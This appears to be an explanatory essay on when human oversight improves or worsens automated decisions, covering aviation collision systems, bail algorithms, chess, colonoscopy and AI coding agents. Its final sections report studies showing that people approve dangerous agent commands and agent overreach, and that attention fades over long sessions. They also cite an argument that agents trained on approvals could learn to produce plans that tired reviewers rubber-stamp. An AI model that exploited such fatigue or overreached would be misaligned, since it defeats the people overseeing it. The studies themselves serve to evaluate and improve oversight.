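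Lockheed Martin credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots in 12 incidents. The Air Force Research Laboratory counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014, when the Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16 fleet. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that it saved two pilots within the first four months. The Air Force was still expanding and upgrading it in April 2026, according to Holloman Air Force Base's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

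Both counts come from organisations that built the system, and each save is a judgement about what would have happened without it. That judgement is easy when the pilot was unconscious in a dive, but harder when the pilot was awake and might have pulled up a second later. A full assessment would also need the number of needless pull-ups and their consequences. Even so, the case for this system is about as strong as any based on the time test can be, because at worst the pilot cannot respond at all.

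### Two orders over Überlingen

The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) on airliners warns of possible collisions but leaves the manoeuvre to the pilot. It exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft to find their distance and altitude. If another aircraft comes too close, TCAS first issues a traffic advisory so the crew can prepare. If the danger continues, it issues a resolution advisory to climb or descend, and pilots should respond within five seconds. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew receives "climb" and the other "descend".

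On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels were approaching each other at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Air traffic control in Zurich was responsible for both. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau BFU, found that one controller was working at two screens with separate radio frequencies while his colleague rested, a practice managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance had disabled the visual conflict alert and the main telephone lines. A controller in Karlsruhe received an alert about two minutes before the aircraft collided and tried to phone Zurich, but could not get through. The Zurich controller was paying more attention to a delayed Airbus approaching another airport.

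| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS gives both crews a traffic advisory |
| 21:34:49 | The controller notices the conflict and instructs the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 21:34:56 | The Tupolev's crew begin to descend; in the same second, their TCAS issues "climb" and the Boeing's issues "descend" |
| 21:34:58 | The Boeing's captain switches off the autopilot and begins to descend |
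| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev, and the crew acknowledge it |
| 21:35:10 | The Boeing's TCAS issues "increase descent" |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew report their TCAS descent by radio, but the controller does not notice |
| 21:35:24 | The Tupolev's TCAS issues "increase climb" |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on board the two aircraft died. The Tupolev's copilot had pointed out the contradiction three seconds after the first "climb", and the instructor in command had answered that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot spoke up again after "increase climb", eight seconds before the collision. The controller had meanwhile added to the confusion by telling them that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was on their left.

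Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the first two advisories would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them accurately. The Tupolev's crew had enough time to climb but not to find out which of the two orders was right, so they needed a rule, set beforehand, about which one to follow.

The rules contradicted each other. ICAO (2002), a letter the International Civil Aviation Organization sent to governments after the accident, cites 1997 training guidance that pilots should follow TCAS if it conflicts with a controller. But the Tupolev's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. Controllers were supposed to stop giving instructions to an aircraft once its pilot reported a TCAS manoeuvre, but the Boeing's crew did not radio that report until 23 seconds after the advisory, at the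 same time as a call from the Airbus. The BFU listed the inconsistent regulations among the causes of the accident, along with the staffing in Zurich.

In January 2001, two large airliners had nearly collided over Japan in similar circumstances, injuring passengers and crew. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) notes that in both cases a controller's instruction conflicted with an advisory and a crew manoeuvred against the advisory. In August 2002 ICAO asked governments to act urgently. In October the BFU recommended that pilots be required to follow TCAS whatever the controller had instructed. Under the amended procedures in ICAO (2003), pilots must follow the advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. They may depart from it only if following it would endanger the aircraft, and warnings about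 a stall, wind shear or the ground take precedence.

ICAO gave two reasons for putting the TCAS advisory ahead of the controller's instruction. The controller may not know that TCAS has issued an advisory, and TCAS coordinates the advisories it gives the two crews, so a crew that does the opposite of its advisory may fly into the aircraft it is trying to avoid. Neither reason implies that TCAS is generally better than a controller at managing traffic. In this case, though, TCAS had fresher information, because the radar picture in Zurich refreshed only every 12 seconds, or about three times between the advisories and the collision.

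The new rule kept pilots at the controls but removed most of their discretion. A human still approves the action, but training and regulation largely determine the decision in advance. This keeps a person available for exceptional cases, but it also depends on that person complying within a few seconds.

### Too little time to notice a false alarm

However, a short deadline also leaves no time to notice that an alarm is false. A machine that acts at once will act needlessly on every false alarm, and some of those actions will be dangerous. The best-known example is the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which an automated system acted on faulty sensor data.

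The rule accounts for this through K, and a larger K can easily change the result. Suppose the machine is a car's emergency brake on a crowded motorway, where braking needlessly could cause a pile-up. Keep the earlier illustrative numbers (p = 0.5, q = 0.2, L = 1,000) but raise K from 10 to 500. The average loss from asking is still 100, but the average loss from acting at once is now 250. The machine should therefore ask first unless its alarms are right more than 71% of the time. A fast-moving hazard does not by itself justify acting without asking when a needless action could do comparable harm.

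A person with two seconds to decide may be no better at spotting a false alarm, which partly weakens the objection. Inagaki imagines someone driving fast on a dark night when the car warns of an obstacle ahead. The driver sees nothing and wonders whether the alarm is false, but has no time to check and can only trust the warning or ignore it. Asking this driver adds a delay but no real check. A human can filter out false alarms only with enough time and some independent information, such as a clear view of the road.

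Most of the protection against false alarms then has to come from the design. Engineers can add independent sensors, which raises p, or choose an action that does little harm when it is needless, which lowers K. They can also let a person correct the action after it has begun. For emergencies where waiting for a veto would take too long, Inagaki proposed adding a level 6.5 to the ten-level scale of automation. At this level, the machine tells the human what it is going to do and acts at once, so the action is less of a surprise.

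Letting the human cancel the action has drawbacks too. Inagaki describes driving experiments in which a car intervened to prevent a collision. The car prevented the collisions when drivers could not override it, but some drivers found this unacceptable. When drivers could override it, some misunderstood why it was intervening, and the protection sometimes failed. An F-16 pilot knows that an automatic pull-up means the ground is close, but a driver whose steering wheel suddenly resists may not know that there is a car in the next lane.

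Better software can sometimes reduce both false alarms and missed hazards. ACAS X, an alternative to the current version of TCAS, cut the probability of a near mid-air collision by about 20% in simulations, according to ICAO. It also produced fewer unnecessary alerts and fewer advisories that reversed an earlier one.

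## When human corrections make a better machine worse

A reviewer can correct many of a machine's mistakes and still make the results worse. Suppose a machine decides 1,000 cases and gets 5% of them wrong, which is 50 errors. A human then checks every decision and may override the machine. The reviewer corrects 40% of the errors, or 20 of them, but also wrongly overrides 3% of the 950 right decisions. This adds 28.5 errors on average, so the total rises from 50 to 58.5. An organisation that records the 20 corrections but never checks the other overrides will conclude that review is working.

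### The break-even point

Call the machine's error rate e, the share of its errors that the reviewer catches c, and the share of its right decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns f. For each case, review removes c × e errors on average and adds f × (1 − e). It reduces the total only if

f < c × e / (1 − e)

For a reviewer who catches 40% of errors, the limit on f is 2.1% when the machine errs in 5% of cases and 0.4% when it errs in 1%. At the lower limit, the reviewer can overturn only about one right decision in 250. The table shows the results for one reviewer (c = 40%, f = 3%) over 1,000 cases with four different machines.

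| Machine's error rate | Errors caught | Errors added | Effect of review | Limit on f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 24 | 56 fewer errors | 10% |
| 10% | 40 | 27 | 13 fewer errors | 4.4% |
| 5% | 20 | 28.5 | 8.5 more errors | 2.1% |
| 1% | 4 | 29.7 | 25.7 more errors | 0.4% |

The reviewer performs equally well in every row, so review that was worthwhile with an organisation's first machine can become harmful after an upgrade. Real reviewers may adapt, however, by overriding a better machine less often.

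For yes-or-no decisions, the same test has a simpler form: more than half of the overrides must be right. In the opening example only 20 of 48.5 were, or 41%. This version is easier to apply, because an organisation only has to find out what happened in the cases where the human overrode the machine. (If there are more than two possible answers, a reviewer can also replace one wrong answer with another, which changes nothing.)

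Often one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other. The limit on f must then be multiplied by the harm of the mistake that the override removes, divided by the harm of the mistake it risks. Suppose a program that screens scans is wrong about 5% of those it clears and 5% of those it flags, and missing a disease is ten times as bad as ordering a needless follow-up. A reviewer who catches 40% of the errors can wrongly overturn up to 21% of the correct "clear" results and still do more good than harm. For correct "follow up" results, the limit is 0.21%. The reviewer in the table, who wrongly overturns 3% of correct results, therefore helps with the scans the program clears but does harm with those it flags.

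This suggests letting the reviewer override the machine in one direction only, by adding a follow-up but not cancelling one. British nuclear inspectors expect a similar one-way rule for power plant safety systems.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The break-even formula takes the reviewer's error rates as given and doesn't explain them. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, offer one explanation of how a person with a good machine's advice can end up less accurate than the machine. In their model a person has to estimate an unknown quantity, such as the value of a house. The person has some evidence, receives the machine's estimate, and combines the two. Four numbers determine how well this goes:

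- P, the precision of the prior, which is what anyone could guess before looking at the case
- H, the precision of the human's own evidence
- M, the precision of the machine's estimate
- s, the information overlap, which is the share of the machine's information that the human already has

Precision is one divided by the variance of the errors, so higher is better. The person in the model knows how precise both sources are and weights them accordingly. The person's only mistake is to treat the machine's estimate as independent evidence when it partly rests on the same facts. For example, a valuer who knows the floor area of a house and adjusts towards the estimate of a program that also used the floor area has counted it twice.

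A doctor who counts the same evidence twice can greatly overestimate the chance of disease. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and a program each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them has examined a patient and flags the disease, the chance that the patient has it is 6.5%. If both flag it based on separate evidence, the chance is 83%. Amin and colleagues use these figures to show how valuable an independent second opinion can be. But if both flags are based on the same shadow on the same X-ray, the second adds almost nothing. The chance stays near 6.5%, while a doctor who treats the flags as independent will believe it is 83%.

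In the model, the machine alone has an expected squared error of 1 / (P + M). For the person with the machine's advice, it is

1 / T + 2sM / T², where T = P + H + M

The first term is what the person would achieve if the two sources really were independent. The second is the penalty for overlap. Setting the two expected errors against each other and simplifying, the machine does better alone when

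2sM × (P + M) > H × (P + H + M)

The left side comes from the overlap penalty and the right side from the benefit of adding the human's evidence. As the machine improves, the left side grows with the square of M, while the right side grows only in proportion to it. With any fixed overlap above zero, the left side therefore wins eventually. The value of M at which the two sides are equal is the automation threshold:

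M = [H − 2sP + √((H − 2sP)² + 8sH(P + H))] / 4s

A more precise human raises the threshold. More overlap lowers it, and so does a more precise prior, because the human's evidence then has less to add. With P and H both set to 1, M is simply the machine's precision as a multiple of the human's, and the best arrangement depends on M as follows:

| Information overlap | Human alone is best | Human with advice is best | Machine alone is best |
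|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Never | M up to 3.1 | M above 3.1 |
| 0.45 | Never | M up to 1.55 | M above 1.55 |
| 0.67 | M below 0.68 | M from 0.68 to 1.10 | M above 1.10 |
| Above 0.75 | M below 1 | Never | M above 1 |

When the human and the machine overlap little in what they know, the machine has to be about three times as precise as the human before it should work alone. Once the overlap passes 0.75, the machine only has to be more precise than the human, and the pair is not the best choice at any level of precision. The table also shows that a person does better without advice from a weak machine that mostly repeats what they already know.

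In this model, removing an ideally rational human would never improve accuracy, because such a person would know which part of the machine's estimate was new and give the rest no extra weight. Amin and colleagues conclude that the case for automation in the model comes entirely from people's misuse of the advice, and that training people or improving displays would raise the threshold. They also suggest training machines to predict what humans miss.

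Even the ideal human can add very little, though. If the overlap is 0.45 and the machine is twice as precise as the human, the person who double-counts has an expected squared error about 9% higher than the machine's. The ideal person's is only about 0.6% lower than the machine's, which may not justify paying someone to do the job.

Amin and colleagues slightly overstate their model's result when they describe automation as ultimately unavoidable if machines keep improving and people don't learn to use them better. If the overlap is zero, the left side of the inequality is zero too, and no machine is good enough to do better alone. They argue that overlap stays roughly constant while machines get better at using the same kind of data, but a new sensor or a change in how people work could shift it. The thresholds show how the forces interact, but a particular hospital or court can't use them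 to decide what to do until the overlap has been measured in real jobs.

### Experiments with human and machine together

In experiments, as in the model, advice helps the person on average, but the pair still performs worse than the machine alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

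The differences here are in Hedges' g, which counts in standard deviations (0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium). People with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The result depended heavily on whether that was the human or the AI. When the human was better, the combination beat the human alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

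One study in the pool found that human involvement lowered accuracy on one task and raised it on another, with the same AI accuracy and the same kind of participants. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time and people alone 55%. People who saw the AI's answers were right 69% of the time, four percentage points less than the AI alone. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. If so, human review works better on tasks where people outperform the machine than on tasks where they don't. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer did not significantly affect whether the pair outperformed the better of the two working alone.

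A follow-up on generative AI found the loss again, although there had been some reason to think it was fading. These experiments mostly tested AI systems that are now old, and *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on overseeing AI systems, points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among its studies from 2022 and 2023. The follow-up, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, this time by 0.35.

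That last figure comes from the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction, and people made only small checks. Both analyses use the better of two noisy results as the benchmark, which makes the benchmark look slightly better than it is. Still, a loss that appears in two nearly separate sets of studies is unlikely to be an accident. The loss is an average over laboratory tasks, so it doesn't show how an experienced professional with much more at stake would do.

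### Judges who overrode a bail algorithm

Many American judges see a risk score when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of the research, warns that a risk tool that outperforms judges on its own may not improve their decisions when they use it as advice. It finds that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on what judges decide.

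*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. A simple points system, based on facts such as age and criminal record, recommended whether to release or detain each defendant before trial, and the judges could override it for any reason. They detained 12% of the defendants it would have released and released 54% of those it would have detained. By law, the judges were supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial.

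A judge might override the algorithm only because he or she prefers to release more people, and that preference doesn't show how accurately the judge predicts misconduct. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest scores.

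A person in jail can't miss a court date, so nobody knows how the detained defendants would have behaved. The study gets around this because cases were assigned to judges almost at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. The researchers plotted misconduct against release rates across the 62 judges and extended the line to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone. They repeated this for different cut-offs on the risk score.

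About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their decisions raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. An estimated 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by choosing whom to release at random, though this estimate is imprecise (the standard error is 14 points). The misconduct rate among released defendants was 15.9%, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everyone had been released. If that estimate is right, the defendants the judges jailed were on average less risky than those they released.

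The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues and for similar-looking defendants, so the difference seems to lie in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and ability to pay, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges' release rate also fell by as much as 12 percentage points after they heard an unrelated case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

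Letting only the better judges override the algorithm would be difficult because they are hard to identify. Experience, politics and legal training didn't predict who they were, although former police officers were less likely to be among them. The estimates for individual judges are also too noisy to rely on. However, judges' performance in the first half of their cases did predict their performance in the second half, so a court that kept records for long enough might be able to give some judges more discretion than others.

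Other goals the judges may have had, such as preventing violence or treating racial groups fairly, don't seem to explain these results. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they counted only violent arrests and when they weighted crimes by their social cost. The judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be fairer by race.

The conditions in this court may matter more. Judges usually decided before the hearing, using the report that contained the algorithm's inputs, and hearings generally lasted less than five minutes. They had some extra facts but little chance to learn anything new, which in Amin's terms probably means high overlap. A judge who questioned the defendant might do better. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) supports overrides when the data contain errors or a case has unusual features, but judges have little chance to discover either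 in a five-minute hearing.

More pressure on judges doesn't seem to help. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain, but misconduct barely changed. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment, in which judges received recommendations in only some cases, to show that a recommendation of leniency raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. This fits the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, perhaps because judges who follow the algorithm get less of the blame. If so, the consequences that lead judges to override recommendations may differ from the consequences for defendants and the public.

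### When humans stopped helping chess programs

Chess used to be the standard example of a human improving a superhuman machine. In eight large "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008, players could consult any computer and any other person. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* reported that a pair of amateurs won the first, even though three grandmasters with computer help had also reached the closing rounds. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) describes the human-computer teams of those years as better than the best humans and the best machines. Often the human decided which program to follow when several disagreed, rather than choosing the moves directly.

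Human-computer teams in freestyle chess may have had a smaller lead over computers playing alone than their reputation suggests. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used Stockfish 4, a program from 2013, to grade 850 freestyle performances and about as many by computers alone in the same years. The teams took 85 of the top 100 places when ranked by how often they chose the move Stockfish rated best, but they did slightly worse than the computers on the size of their errors.

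By 2017 a program had won a large freestyle chess tournament, and the best human-computer team came third. Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024), a post on an economics blog, says that engines had been too strong for years for a human to add anything by choosing between them. It also describes a newer system in which choosing between programs is useful again, but a program does the choosing. That system combines up to ten AI players and beats AlphaZero, one of the strongest, playing alone.

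Correspondence chess players may use engines and have days to think, which gives them far more time to contribute. Before strong engines existed, Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses, according to *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. In the 32nd championship, no one except the last-placed player won or lost more than two games, according to a forum thread, *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champio*. The 34th began in December 2024, and Tani (2026) wrote in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* that 54% of its games had finished, all as draws.

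Some players think the human still helps. A contributor to ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* argues that a person with an engine, endgame tables and a library of deeply analysed openings is still stronger than the best engine. The draws don't disprove this, because good engines may now defend so well that even a helpful human can't win. But they do mean that human help now rarely changes the result.

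This thin evidence suggests that human judgement about chess moves stopped helping sometime between 2008 and 2017. The useful human skills had changed before that. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, reports that once engines were strong, ordinary playing strength mattered less and skill in selecting and tuning engines mattered more. People may therefore still be useful in designing a system after they have stopped being useful in its individual decisions.

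### Passing only the doubtful cases to a human

An organisation doesn't have to choose between reviewing everything and reviewing nothing. Under deferral, the machine decides the cases it is sure of and passes the rest to a human. The break-even formula shows where to draw the line. Rearranged, it says that review helps in a particular case if the machine's chance of being wrong in that case satisfies

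e > f / (c + f)

For the reviewer in the opening example, who catches 40% of errors and wrongly overturns 3% of right answers, the threshold is 7%. The machine's average error rate was 5%, which is why reviewing everything did harm. But suppose its errors were unevenly spread:

| | Cases | Machine's errors | Errors caught | Errors added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cases (1% wrong) | 900 | 9 | 3.6 | 26.7 |
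| Hard cases (41% wrong) | 100 | 41 | 16.4 | 1.8 |

Nearly all the damage comes from the easy cases. If the reviewer sees only the 100 hard ones, total errors fall from 50 to about 35, whereas reviewing every case raises them to 58.5. The reviewer would probably make false overrides more often on hard cases than on easy ones, but the limit for hard cases is 28%, which leaves a wide margin.

Many deferral methods go further and hand the case to a human without showing the machine's answer. This prevents the person from double-counting evidence the machine also used, and deferral helps if the person would be wrong in fewer than 41% of the hard cases. However, any useful information in the machine's answer is lost. Another option is to combine independent human and machine answers. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that mixed groups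 outperform doctors or AI systems alone because the two make different errors.

Deferral works only if the machine is less confident on hard cases than on easy ones. If its 50 errors were spread evenly, each case would have a 5% chance of being wrong, which is below the 7% threshold, so no case would be worth passing to a human. Even in the favourable example, nine errors are in easy cases, which no human reviews because the machine is confident.

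The human also has to be good at the cases the machine finds hard, and this is far from certain. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues that compared human-AI teams with the AI alone on examples unlike its training data. On three difficult tasks, the teams did no better. Nor can an expert easily say in advance where a human is needed. *Modeling the Centaur* built simulated chess teams from a program that imitates human play and a much stronger engine, and found that an expert could identify only a small part of their relative advantages. (A person who sees nothing but hard cases may also get out of practice on ordinary ones.)

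Direct evidence for dividing the work between human and machine is encouraging but limited. Only three experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis assigned them separate parts of a task beforehand. The average result was positive (0.22) but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where human and AI divided the work, but they call this comparison exploratory, and those studies may have differed from the rest in other ways.

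Setting the threshold well requires records of how both the human and the machine did on the same kinds of case. Amin and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Peng, Garg and Kleinberg that without such joint data, no method of combining predictions can be relied on to do better than both the human alone and the machine alone, except under restrictive conditions. Deferral makes those records harder to collect, because once the machine decides the easy cases alone, nobody finds out what a human would have said about them. The organisation therefore has to keep sending a few easy cases to people to check whether the threshold is still right.

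## How supervising a machine weakens the supervisor

People who supervise a machine do less of the work themselves and may get worse at it as a result, but the break-even formulas treat a reviewer's ability as fixed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial control rooms, explains why this decline happens and why it matters most when the machine fails.

### Bainbridge's argument

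A designer who considers operators unreliable will automate as much of their work as possible. The operators keep the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate, which tend to be rare and difficult. They also have to watch the machine and take over if it goes wrong.

According to Bainbridge, this arrangement removes most of what a person needs in order to take over:

- **Manual skill.** A practised operator moves a process to a new setting in a few smooth steps. One who is out of practice overshoots, and then can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from the last clumsy correction.
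- **Knowledge of the process.** People recall what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the supervisors of her day were living off skills from their years of manual work, which the next generation would never acquire.
- **A picture of the current state.** Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly has no such picture.

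The machine usually hands over because something is wrong, so the operator then needs more skill than on an ordinary day.

Bainbridge cites laboratory studies showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. An alarm can replace this constant watching, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Like Wiener, Bainbridge notes that people can't keep up with a much faster computer, so its supervisor can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

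Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators get so little experience of intervening. She drew on other people's studies and didn't estimate the size of any of these effects. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review with case studies from three fields, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies she described remained.

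Air France flight 447 shows how little time a handover can leave the crew. On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris was cruising at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected. One of the two copilots at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, stalled, and hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

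The speed readings had returned within about a minute. The BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, found that the copilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed there. They had never practised this skill, so they couldn't have lost it by relying on the autopilot, which normally did that part of the flying and rarely stopped.

### Attention, bias and skill

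A supervisor can miss a machine's error for three reasons, and each needs its own remedy. When attention falls, the person could still spot the error but has stopped looking carefully, so a break may help. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can affect someone who is rested and skilled, and hiding the machine's answer removes its influence. Deskilling is the loss of an ability that a person no longer practices because a machine does the work, and neither a break nor hiding the machine's answer will restore it.

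Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a large experiment on attention. Claude Code is an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks in steps such as editing files and running commands, and it can ask the user to approve each step. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

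Falling attention explains only part of this result, since testers missed about five in six of the commands even early on. They also had none of their own files at risk in the test environment, and those who got through 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start.

The broadest evidence on automation bias is a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) summarises the review as finding that people with an imperfect aid follow its wrong advice and miss problems it fails to flag. Experts do this too, and neither training nor instructions have prevented it. Telling reviewers to stay alert is therefore unlikely to be enough.

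### Did AI make Polish doctors worse at colonoscopy?

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI system for spotting polyps. The system was on for some days and off for others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

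The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed the result.

AI may not have caused the whole drop. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The centres also became much busier, with examinations rising from 795 to 1,382. This was mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022 and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The patients and the pace of work may have changed in ways the adjustment missed. The centres with the highest detection rates beforehand had the largest falls, which may be partly because chance had raised their earlier rates. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed, although these were too rare for this to be strong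 evidence.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who got used to AI's help became less motivated and less focused without it. Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost skill. They had an average of 27.6 years' experience, so losing much of their skill in three months would be surprising. Automation bias can't be the direct cause either, because on days without AI there was no output to accept.

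*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed, and counted the examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
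|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment, neither group differed significantly between the first and last phases. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. The two trials also used different measures, and some inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in the Polish study. Medical AI could plausibly cause a lasting loss of skill, but this has not been proven.

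### Approving what AI agents do

Many people now supervise AI agents by answering approval requests. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users approve 97% of them. Most requests are harmless, so a perfect reviewer might approve just as many, and the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. How people respond to requests they should refuse is better evidence.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Some of the unsafe requests looked innocent in isolation. For example, an agent asks to send a report to an approved auditor, but the report contains raw data that the user had said not to share. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces:

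| What the reviewer sees | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

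Showing the volunteers more information cut unsafe approvals by more than half but doubled the time per request. The difference between the last two interfaces could be due to chance. An extra 17 seconds per request would take 28 minutes a day for someone who answers 100 requests, whereas these volunteers answered only 12 in a session of about 20 minutes.

Another experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), found that people approved 40.3% of the requests in which an agent was going beyond its task. Among the first 94 participants, those who wrote their own rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who reviewed actions as they came up.

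Evidence from real work is harder to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Reviewers left 22% fewer comments per review in their latest reviews than in their earliest. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but that includes time in the queue, so it doesn't show that anyone read more carefully.

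The agents also improved during 2025, and Yu and colleagues did not measure the code's quality, so reviewers may have been right to approve more of it. Fewer comments are also weak evidence of laziness, since reviewers have less to explain when they approve something. Still, the software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

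In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default for many Claude Code users in place of individual approvals. In its experiment, the check blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands (89.0%). The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have caught 89.6%. Anthropic was testing its own product and doesn't report how often the check blocked harmless commands in the experiment. Even so, the testers added so little that asking people to approve every command looks like a poor use of their attention.

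In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because supervising an agent tires people, distances them from the work and gives them less practice at the thinking that supervision requires. They add that if developers treat users' approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, agents may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed plans that tired people approve. Those plans would make careful review even less likely.

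Mitchell and colleagues base this argument on studies of many kinds of automation, and they describe the training loop as potential. The evidence is stronger for its early steps than for its last. People approve dangerous actions, and approve more of them as a session goes on, but that doesn't show that agents have learned to exploit this tendency.

### When to take control back from an agent

A supervisor could also leave an agent alone most of the time and step in when trouble seems likely. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, model this choice. Their central assumption is that errors come in clusters, because an agent that misreads a file may base its next steps on the misreading. In simplified form:

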